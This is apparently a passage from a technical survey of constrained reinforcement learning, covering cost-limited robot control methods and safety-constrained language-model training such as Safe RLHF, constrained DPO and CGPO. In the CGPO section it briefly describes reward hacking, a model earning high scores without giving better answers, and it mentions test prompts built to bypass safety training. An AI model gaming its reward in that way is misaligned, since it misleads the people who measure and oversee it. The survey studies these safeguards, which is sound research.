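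Multipliers need much less computation. In the problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, evaluating a policy takes about 20,000 multiplications, while OptCMDP has to solve a linear program with 20,000 unknowns. The gap widens as the number of states grows, and the linear program becomes impossible to solve when states are camera images or sentences.

A Lagrange multiplier only changes the reward, so a designer can combine it with any method for learning from a single reward. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* takes this approach to problems with an unlimited number of states, provided that a small number of unknown features determines how the states change. Its bounds on regret and violation, of order K^(3/4)/ζ, do not depend on the number of states. Müller and colleagues note that most modern algorithms for safe learning with neural networks also use multipliers,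 although the proofs for small problems do not apply to them.

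## Cost limits in neural-network control policies

At every step, a simulated humanoid robot in *CRAX* reads 376 numbers about the state of its body and chooses 17 signals for its joints. It almost never reads the same 376 numbers twice, so OptCMDP's method of counting visits to each state won't work. The policy is instead a neural network, a function with at least thousands of adjustable parameters θ. The learner improves it by gradient steps, small changes to θ in the direction that raises the estimated reward fastest.

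Each update produces a new policy on which the learner has no data, so it runs a batch of episodes and averages their costs before updating again. On Safety-Gymnasium, the suite of simulated robot tasks most widely used in this research, a batch is often 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is a total cost of 25 per episode. If each step costs 0 or 1, an episode can cost from 0 to 1,000, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence width of about 300. Reducing that width to 5 would take about 74 million steps for a single policy, while a whole training run is often 10 million. Real episode costs vary much less than the inequality allows for. If their standard deviation is 20, the batch average has a standard error of 4.5, but the learner has no guarantee that the variation is that small.

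The average cost also doesn't show which actions caused it. To estimate this, the learner trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future cost from each state. These predictions are used to estimate the cost advantage A_c(s,a), which is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s compared with the policy's usual behaviour there. If the critic underestimates the cost of a hazard, the error can repeat at every update instead of averaging out like batch noise.

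With estimates like these, no learning algorithm can determine which networks satisfy a relaxed or tightened limit. The methods now used instead still rely on slack, tightened limits and weighted penalties on cost, but their proofs cover only idealised versions of the algorithms researchers run.

### Limiting each step

One solution is to keep each new policy so close to the old one that the old data still describe it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from an exact identity. Let c(π) be the discounted cost, with discount factor γ. Then

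c(π′) − c(π) = (average of A_c under π′) / (1 − γ).

The average runs over the states that the new policy π′ visits, which the learner hasn't seen. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) uses the states that the old policy visited instead. At each update, it maximises the average reward advantage over those states, subject to two conditions:

- c(π) + (average of A_c over the old states) / (1 − γ) ≤ τ;
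- the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most δ.

The second condition defines a trust region, within which the substitution is roughly right. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

τ + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. The discounted cost can't exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. A stricter version of the update would guarantee feasibility, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

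For a neural network, even the trust-region problem is too hard to solve exactly, so CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations. Let g and b be their gradients, and let H be a matrix that measures how quickly the policy changes with its parameters. The step Δθ then solves

maximise g·Δθ subject to c(π) − τ + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ.

When the cost condition is active, the solution is Δθ = s H⁻¹(g − λb), where s sets the step length. CPO therefore also gives cost a weight λ, but it calculates λ from scratch at each update instead of keeping a running total. If no step in the trust region meets the linearised limit, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the region allows. Finally, it shortens the step until the batch estimates satisfy both conditions.

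To allow for the remaining errors, Achiam and colleagues add to each step's cost a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. This tightens the limit, but they give no error probability for the amount of tightening. In simulations with small networks, CPO kept this adjusted cost close to the limit for most of training.

Later results are less favourable. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested CPO on Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. At the end of training, CPO's cost was 26.9 on the PointGoal task and 33.3 on CarButton. A successor, C-TRPO, reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) presents this as a guarantee of safety throughout training, but in practice the region also depends on estimated costs. In the *CSPO* tests, C-TRPO's cost on CarButton was 34.8 at the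 end of training.

### Why multipliers overshoot

Multiplier methods usually build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ) × A).

Here A is the advantage of an action, and ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between, for example, 0.8 and 1.2, so moving the policy further in one update does not raise the objective. PPO-Lag, which OpenAI tested on *Safety Gym* in 2019, replaces the reward advantage A_r with A_r − λA_c, where A_c is the cost advantage. After each batch, it adjusts λ by the dual update described earlier.

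As in the two-policy example, the price is a running total, so it reacts late and the cost swings around the limit. Let e be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and u the amount by which the price exceeds its correct value. In a simplified model, each update adds ηe to u, while the gradual change in the policy subtracts ku from e, for some constant k. These are the equations of a frictionless spring, and each full swing takes about 2π/√(ηk) updates, or 63 if η = 0.01 and k = 1.

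The correct multiplier on the cost can also change during training. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. The multiplier method roughly respected the limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run. The multiplier then needed to rise faster than its update rule allowed, and the cost spiked. In simpler tasks, starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations but sometimes greatly reduced the reward.

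Noise in the cost estimates also disturbs the Lagrange multiplier. With a standard error of 4.5, a policy whose true cost is 25 will often have an estimated cost of 20 or 30, and the multiplier changes in response. A smaller η averages out more of the noise but delays the multiplier's response even further.

CPPO-PID, also called PPOPID, reduces the delay by using a PID controller from engineering. Its penalty weight depends on the running total of the excess, the current excess and how fast the cost is changing. In the spring model, the term for the current excess acts as friction, so the swings die down. In *CRAX*, CPPO-PID's violation during training was lower than PPO-Lag's on every easy-level task where either method exceeded the limit.

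### ESPO: a band around the limit

Another family of methods uses no price. The simplest, CRPO, takes a step to raise reward if the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to lower cost if it is not. Near the limit, it keeps switching between the two. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, avoid some of this switching with an algorithm called ESPO. It places a band around the limit, from τ + h⁻ to τ + h⁺, where h⁻ is zero or negative and h⁺ is zero or positive:

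- above the band, the learner updates only to reduce cost;
- inside the band, it updates for both reward and cost;
- below the band, it updates only to raise reward.

Inside the band, raising reward and lowering cost may conflict. Let g_r be the direction that raises reward fastest and g_c the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the angle between them is more than 90°, ESPO removes from each the part that opposes the other, then takes a weighted average. Suppose g_r = (2, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1). Their plain average, (0.5, 0.5), raises reward but leaves cost unchanged. The corrected directions are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 1), improves both reward and cost, at least for a small step.

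ESPO also changes the batch size. On the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot must not move too fast, it collects about 22,000 steps per batch when the directions conflict and 12,000 otherwise, instead of the usual 20,000. ESPO needed 7.3 million steps in total, compared with 10 million for PPO-Lag and two other methods. Gu and colleagues report that ESPO earned more reward than all three and stayed within the limit, which PPO-Lag had difficulty doing. In another task, ESPO made 3 of its 500 updates purely to reduce cost, compared with 322 for CRPO.

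Gu and colleagues set the band by hand for each task, so although it resembles the slack in earlier methods, it is not a confidence width calculated from the data. It determines only the direction of the next update, not which policies the learner may choose. For Hopper, with a limit of 25, the band runs from 16 to 34. For a walking robot, it has no upper edge, so the learner never prioritizes cost, however far it exceeds the limit.

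An optional rule also narrows the band during training by subtracting 1/T of its current width at each of T updates. This leaves about 37% of the original width, so Hopper's ±9 would become ±3.3. A confidence width shrinks because evidence accumulates, but ESPO's band would narrow on schedule even if the cost estimates became no more accurate. The estimates may not improve, because every batch comes from a new policy.

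ESPO has a convergence proof for problems with a finite number of states. The proof uses a fixed h⁺ of order √(SA) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T), for S states and A actions. This resembles a slack for statistical error, but T counts updates, not observations, and the proof separately requires accurate cost estimates at each update. With 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and 500 updates, h⁺ would be at least several hundred, which is more than the maximum possible discounted cost of 100. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the training run, but in practice researchers keep the last one.

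### CSPO: scaling the correction by sensitivity

A gradient step of a given length can change the cost a little or a lot, depending on the current policy. Suppose the cost is 10 above the limit. If moving the parameters by one unit in the best direction lowers the cost by 2, the learner must move 5 units to reach the limit. If the same move lowers the cost by 20, half a unit is enough. But the length of an ordinary multiplier step is proportional to the slope, so the step is ten times as long in the steeper case and reduces the cost a hundred times as much. It can therefore easily overshoot.

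CSPO corrects for this. Let G(θ) be the estimated cost minus the limit, and ‖∇G‖ its slope. The shortest step back to the limit has length G/‖∇G‖, and CSPO aims for a fraction α of it by adding a penalty to the multiplier objective:

(α/2) × max(0, G)² / ‖∇G‖².

The slope is fixed during each round of updates. The total price on cost then becomes

λ + α × max(0, G) / ‖∇G‖².

The multiplier λ still adjusts slowly, while the second term responds at once to a violation and disappears when the cost is within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the second term leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged. Their proof that a single step reduces the violation applies only to violations above a threshold proportional to 1/α. In practice, they smooth and cap the measured slope because its batch estimates are noisy.

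The CSPO experiments used nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. The table gives the average reward over the last 100 training epochs (batches), with average cost in brackets. Both averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,043 (18.0) |
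| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 5,451 (15.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,749 (15.3) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,597 (23.2) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) | 68 (16.5) |
| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.65 (34.8) |
| CarGoal | 27.11 (24.0) | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 23.07 (28.3) |
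| PointButton | 10.15 (24.4) | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 6.50 (28.9) |
| PointGoal | 23.79 (23.7) | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 19.34 (24.8) |

Of these four methods, only CSPO has an average cost within the limit on every task. Among the methods within the limit on each task, it also earns the highest reward, except on HalfCheetah, where CPPO-PID and C-TRPO earn about 40% more. Many of the other differences in reward are small. On Ant, CSPO earns 3% more than PPO-Lag, and their confidence intervals overlap. Belouadah and colleagues chose separate values of α for locomotion (0.85) and navigation (0.3).

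CSPO's clearest gain over PPO-Lag is in recovery time. On PointGoal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs to get back within the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lag, and it exceeded the limit in 66 epochs instead of 112. On Ant, it recovered in 5.2 epochs instead of 14.0, but both methods exceeded the limit in about 122 epochs. On PointButton, CSPO exceeded the limit in 104 epochs, compared with 83 for PPO-Lag. A method that keeps its average cost just below the limit will still exceed it often.

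### How benchmarks measure safety

Most benchmarks evaluate the final policy by its average cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Safety-Gymnasium as designed around limits on expected total cost, so a method that restricts every step solves a different problem. *CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. For learning from stored data, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the standard test, which requires the average cost divided by the limit to be at most 1. It uses three training runs with 20 test episodes each. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit at zero and runs 300 test episodes for each of five training runs.

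In all these tests, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, and the headline scores exclude violations during training. Some papers report those separately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives the share of training episodes that exceed the limit and the average excess in those episodes. Belouadah and colleagues' measure of violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training, when the policy is least experienced. In some of Gu and colleagues' experiments, the learner ignores cost for the first 40 of 500 epochs to encourage exploration.

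An appendix to *CRAX* reports positive violation over the whole of training, as a fraction of the limit, for four methods: PPO-Lag, PPOPID, a penalty method called P3O and a trust-region method called FOCOPS. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, all four met the limit at the end, but only FOCOPS did so throughout training. P3O exceeded the limit by an average of more than 100%. Over all tasks and difficulty levels, P3O most often had the highest reward of any safe method, but a table of final results would not show its main drawback, the violations during training.

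Meeting the cost limit can also be weak evidence that a method controls cost, since ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, met the limit on two of the eight *CRAX* tasks at the easiest level. Small differences in reward are also unreliable. The 95% confidence interval in *CRAX* extended about 22% either side of the mean with five training runs per method, and about 40% with three. Settings unrelated to safety can matter more than the choice of method. On one task, tightening PPO's clipping range raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS.

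## Cost limits learned from human judgements in language-model training

A language model is also a neural-network policy, with a prompt as the situation and a response as the action. In the robot simulations, a program computes the cost of each step exactly, and only the average is uncertain. No program can compute how harmful a response is, so people have to judge. Training uses far more responses than people can read, so developers usually train another model to predict people's judgements and apply the limit to its predictions. Generating more responses does not correct that model's errors.

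### Safe RLHF

The usual way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

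People who give responses a single overall ranking have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two, following the labelling scheme of *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human safety judgements. Crowdworkers first label a response harmful if it poses a risk in any of 14 categories. They then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

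The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harm rankings and the labels. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, its training loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term puts the two responses in order. It would not change if every score rose by 10, so comparisons alone can't show which responses are within a limit. The labels fix the zero point. Roughly, σ(C) is the predicted probability that people would label the response harmful, which is 50% at a score of 0 and 88% at a score of 2. On test data, the first cost model ordered 74% of pairs correctly and got 96% of the labels right. In the two later rounds of training, label accuracy was about 85%.

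The language model then maximises the average reward, subject to a limit on the average cost and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Dai and colleagues enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, gives the update as

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α λ_k J,

where J is a moving average of the predicted cost, minus the limit. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but a low multiplier reacts slowly. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 1, one update raises λ by 4% if λ is 1 and by only 0.4% if λ is 0.1. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a dataset that many later methods use, also divides the training loss by 1 + λ. A multiplier of 9 therefore gives cost 90% of the weight without making the updates ten times larger.

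Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times on Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. On the test prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model, Beaver-v3, gained 364 Elo points in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness, which means it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B under the Elo formula. They also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and all gave a worse combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjusted multiplier.

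These results are dated. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to half of the test prompts, which left a lot of room for improvement, and current models start from a very different level. But researchers still use Beaver-v3 as a baseline and its reward and cost models as judges.

### Why the limit applies to the average

Dai and colleagues started with a stricter goal, a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. A language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability, however small, and training sees only a sample of them, so no training run can establish this. They therefore limited the average cost instead, which lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. All three models in this table meet a limit of zero:

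| Cost scores of the responses | Average | Share harmful | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −2, half at +2 | 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 90% at −1, 10% at +9 | 0 | 10% | 9 |
| 20% at −2, 80% at +0.5 | 0 | 80% | 0.5 |

The limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't cap how many responses are harmful or how harmful the worst ones are. A stricter limit helps only partly. Beaver-v3 was trained with a limit of −3, which a model could still meet if a quarter of its responses were harmful, with a cost of +3, and the rest had a cost of −5.

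Using the predicted probability of harm, σ(C), as the cost reduces how much safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average, because this cost can't fall below zero. If the average is at most 0.05, at most 10% of responses can have a predicted probability of harm of 50% or more.

### Limiting the whole distribution of harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Their method, RAD, is based on first-order stochastic dominance. A new model's costs are stochastically smaller than a reference model's if, for every cost threshold, the new model is no more likely to exceed it. Equivalently, Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1, where Q(q) is the cost that a share q of a model's responses does not exceed.

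If the new model's costs are stochastically smaller, it is also at least as safe by every spectral risk measure. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the Q(q) in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. Equal weights give the ordinary average, while putting all the weight on the worst 5% gives the conditional value at risk, which banks use for rare large losses.

Often neither of two models dominates the other, so RAD uses a softer requirement. It adds up the improvements,

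G = ∫ w(q) max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq,

and requires G to be at least κ. The designer chooses κ and the weights w(q), and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the requirement. The learner estimates the Q(q) from sampled responses and uses a smoothed version of G that it can improve by gradient steps.

G includes only improvements, so a model can meet the requirement while its worst responses get worse. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of −2 and half have a cost of +2, while 90% of the new model's responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +10. With equal weights, G is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, although the average cost of the worst tenth has risen from 2 to 10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that G does not certify dominance. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would detect the problem in this example, because G would be zero. A limit on the total deterioration,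 which is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 here, would enforce dominance more directly.

RAD's requirement is also relative to the reference model. If that model is often harmful, a small κ allows the new one to be almost as harmful. Emphasising rare outcomes takes more data, because the worst 1% of 1,000 responses is only ten. In the experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF with similar helpfulness, on both BeaverTails and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data.

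### Preference optimisation with a cost limit

Safe RLHF has to train three models: the reward model, the cost model and the language model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the reward model. Let π_ref be the starting model and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy for a reward r is then

π_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

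The difference in reward between two responses to a prompt is therefore β times the difference in log(π_r/π_ref). Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for training the language model directly on comparisons.

A cost limit changes the target to the best policy for r − λc, but people have compared responses only by helpfulness or by harm, not by this combination. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) solves this by training reward and cost models after all and using them to generate the missing comparisons. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, need only two models. They first train π_r on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. The target policy π is proportional to π_r(y) × exp(−λc(y)/β), so

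c(y₁) − c(y₂) = (β/λ) × [log(π_r(y₁)/π(y₁)) − log(π_r(y₂)/π(y₂))].

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula for the harm comparisons leaves π as the only unknown. Training makes the more harmful response less likely than it was under π_r. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, an increase of 0.1 in a response's cost reduces its relative probability by a factor of about 7.

To adjust λ, the learner also needs the average cost itself, which comparisons don't reveal. Du and colleagues ask several people whether each sampled response is unsafe. If a share p answer yes, the estimated cost is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a share of 73% gives an estimated cost of about 1. The multiplier then rises or falls with the average of these estimates.

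The final policy is drawn at random from the K policies produced by K updates. It exceeds the limit by an amount of order 1/√K plus an estimation error, and its shortfall in reward has the same form. The proof assumes a positive margin and a known upper bound on the correct multiplier. It also treats every prompt and response as a separate unknown, and the estimation error grows with the square root of their number. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token responses. The theorem therefore supports the design of the method, but developers cannot use it to work out how much data to collect. A second version of the method collects new comparisons during training, so its guarantee doesn't require the original data to cover all the relevant responses.

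The experiments used two simpler versions. One trains with a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusts λ for 20 steps, using Safe RLHF's cost model in place of human judges. Both build on Alpaca-7B and use about 27,000 helpfulness comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, both versions did better than every baseline. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the adjusted version came second to Beaver-v3. The fixed version needs much less memory than Safe RLHF and runs on a single GPU.

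Du and colleagues also varied the cost limit. The scores come from Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, and higher is better in both columns.

| Limit on average cost | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 increased helpfulness by almost 6 points. One argument for using a limit is that a designer can choose an acceptable injury rate without knowing how much reward each policy earns. A limit of 1.495 on a learned score can't be interpreted like an injury rate, and Du and colleagues chose it because it gave a good trade-off, much as a designer would tune a penalty. The table is also hard to reconcile with their claim that adjusting λ improves the results. With the same prompts and judges, the model trained with λ fixed at 3 scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1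 for helpfulness, better on both than the model trained with an adjusted λ at the chosen limit.

### A fixed penalty for exceeding the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, don't adjust the multiplier at all. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

r(π) − λ max(0, c(π) − τ)

with a fixed λ. This is the same penalty as in Sun's trade-off rule, and the same argument bounds the violation. Pandit and colleagues state that if rewards lie between −R and R, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε whenever λ ≥ R/ε. This is too small by a factor of two. Suppose one policy meets the limit and earns −R, and another exceeds it by 1.9ε and earns R. With λ = R/ε, the second scores R − 1.9R = −0.9R and wins. The guarantee holds if λ ≥ 2R/ε.

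In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment and don't use R, so the theorem gives no figure for the models they trained. The penalty also applies to the average cost, so individual responses can still be harmful.

They also change the cost model. They argue that k responses to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons can push the score of the most harmful of several safe responses above zero. But this counts each label once. The loss that Dai and colleagues give includes the labels of both responses in every comparison, so with five responses, each label is counted four times. If a safe response scores zero and the others score lower, each label term pushes its score down with a gradient of ½, and each comparison pushes it up with a gradient of less than ½. A perfectly fitted model would therefore score it below zero. Real cost models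 don't fit perfectly, and Pandit and colleagues do report that Safe RLHF's cost model scored many safe responses as harmful.

The CS-RLHF cost model learns only from labels on 2,500 prompts and responses, and it outputs a value between 0 and 1. People compared CS-RLHF with three other models on 1,172 prompts, including some designed to bypass safety training. The table shows how often they preferred CS-RLHF, counting a tie as half a win.

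| Compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO (DPO in two stages) | 60% | 52% |
| P-SACPO (a variant of SACPO) | 57% | 51% |

CS-RLHF's gain in harmlessness over Safe RLHF is clear, but its gain over SACPO could be due to chance. On 120 new prompts designed to bypass safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, that test measured safety with the same cost model used to train CS-RLHF. Because CS-RLHF replaces both the cost model and the multiplier, these comparisons don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

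### Applying the limit when the model generates text

Changing the limit in any of these methods requires retraining the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the model unchanged. LARA uses best-of-N sampling, generating several responses to each prompt and returning the one with the highest r − λc.

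They calculate λ once, from a small set of prompts. In the earlier two-policy example, no fixed price could select the right mixture, because at the correct price all mixtures tied. The penalty for moving away from the starting model removes this problem. For each λ there is exactly one best policy,

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β),

and its average cost never rises as λ increases. If the average cost at λ = 0 is too high, a simple search can find the λ at which it equals the limit. The search needs no new text for each λ, because the learner can reweight one set of responses from the starting model.

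The paper bounds the error in λ when the learner has limited prompts and responses, but part of this bound is extremely large. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 2, and β = 1, bringing that part below 0.1 requires about 670 billion responses per prompt. A smaller β requires many more. Best-of-N sampling also only approximates π_λ, so its average cost with the calculated λ might not exactly equal the limit.

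Chittepu and colleagues ran experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. For both language models, best-of-N sampling exceeded the limit at lower values of λ, while higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. They then tested Llama on 1,024 prompts, with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models as judges. Among the methods that don't retrain the language model, LARA with best-of-N gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a preference-optimisation method, and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF was the best overall.

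A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated best-of-N responses similarly whether λ was 0, the calculated 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Across all methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models, so it seems to have rated overall quality. Alternatively, λ may mainly change features that the Safe RLHF models measure but that barely affect other judges' ratings. Human ratings could distinguish the two explanations.

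They also tried using the same λ to guide the choice of each token. This use of λ is only a rule of thumb, because scoring a partial response correctly would require averaging over every possible continuation. When scored with the Safe RLHF models, all three token-by-token methods were less helpful than the starting model.

### Keeping every policy within the limit during training

Safe RLHF can exceed the cost limit during training while its multiplier adjusts. This matters if people see the responses, as they do when they provide the feedback. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy the learner uses to be feasible, including the slightly altered versions it tries in order to decide on the next update.

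Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, learns directly from human judgements, without a reward or cost model. It maximises

r(π) + η × Σ log mᵢ(π),

where mᵢ(π) is the policy's margin, the distance by which its average cost stays below the i-th limit. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound. The effect is the same as a price of η/mᵢ on each cost. With η = 0.01, the price is 0.1 at a margin of 0.1 and 10 at a margin of 0.001. Each update works as follows:

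1. The learner generates responses with the current policy, and several people judge whether each one meets each limit. The share of positive answers gives an estimate of each response's margin, as in Du and colleagues' method.
2. It averages these estimates and subtracts a confidence width, which gives a pessimistic estimate of the policy's margin. This makes the price higher than it would otherwise be.
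3. It changes the policy slightly in many random directions and generates new responses with the same random numbers as before, so that most differences come from the change in policy. People compare each pair for helpfulness and harm, and the results show which direction is best.
4. It moves in that direction, but only so far that no margin can shrink by more than half.

The learner must start from a policy known to meet every limit with a positive margin. With high probability, all policies then stay within the limits and the final reward is close to the best possible. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model already fine-tuned on good examples. Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful responses to half of Safe RLHF's test prompts, would not qualify under a strict limit.

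For this guarantee, a learner with d adjustable parameters needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ judgements to come within ε of the best reward. With ε = 0.1 and only eight parameters, that is about 330 billion judgements, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with eight adjustable parameters and simulated judges. Each run still used about 157 million simulated judgements. The comparison method adjusts a multiplier.

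| | Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | Policies over the limit | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | None | 0.025 |
| Adjusted multiplier | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |

ZO-LBPG stayed within the limit but achieved only about two-thirds of the possible gain in helpfulness. The multiplier method's advantage came partly from breaking the limit, since its policies that stayed within it had an average helpfulness of 2.86.

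The theorem does not explain why these runs were safe. In a smaller simulation with six states and three actions, the theorem's confidence width for each margin would be above 40, while no margin could exceed 4. The learner must therefore have used much narrower widths than the proof requires. It still kept every policy feasible, whereas the multiplier method broke a limit in about two thirds of its updates.

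### Meta's training with several judges

Meta described a method of this kind, constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), in a 2024 paper. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of training methods, CGPO combines a reward model with several judges, some rule-based and others language models. It is designed to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers, and to balance several goals at once.

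Each judge decides whether a response meets a particular requirement, and a response is acceptable only if every judge passes it. A very safe response therefore can't offset an unsafe one, whereas it can under a limit on average cost. But a pass-or-fail judgement doesn't reflect how serious a failure is, and an error by a single judge can exclude a good response.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) states CGPO's objective as maximising the average reward under two conditions. The model can move only a limited distance from its starting point, and the probability that a response passes every judge must be above zero. Taken literally, the second condition is very weak, because a model with one passing response in a million would satisfy it. How strictly the judges' requirements apply therefore depends on how training treats responses that fail.

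*Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that CGPO improved on standard RLHF methods by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general conversation, and by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a harder test that includes technical questions. Both tests measure answer quality, not how often the model breaks its constraints.

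## Testing a chosen policy on fresh data

A learner that has used cost estimates to choose a policy can't rely on the same estimates to show that the policy meets the limit. A policy can have a low estimated cost because its true cost is low, or because the estimate happens to be too low. The more policies the learner compares, the more chances it has to find one whose estimate is too low.

### The selection effect

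Suppose there are 100 candidate policies, the cost of a policy is the probability that it injures a patient, and the limit is 0.10. Every policy has a true cost of 0.12. The learner has 1,000 independent labels for each policy, each recording whether a patient was injured. A policy looks feasible if at most 100 of its labels record an injury. This happens with probability about 2.7% for each policy, so the chance that at least one looks feasible is over 93%. The policies that look feasible have an average estimated cost of about 0.097.

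If we add a policy that costs 0.08 and has a lower reward than the others, it is the only feasible choice. But a learner that picks the highest reward among the policies that look feasible will choose an infeasible one more than 93% of the time. The same thing happens whenever higher reward comes with higher cost, because most of the policies with the highest rewards are infeasible, and the ones that look feasible are those with underestimated costs.

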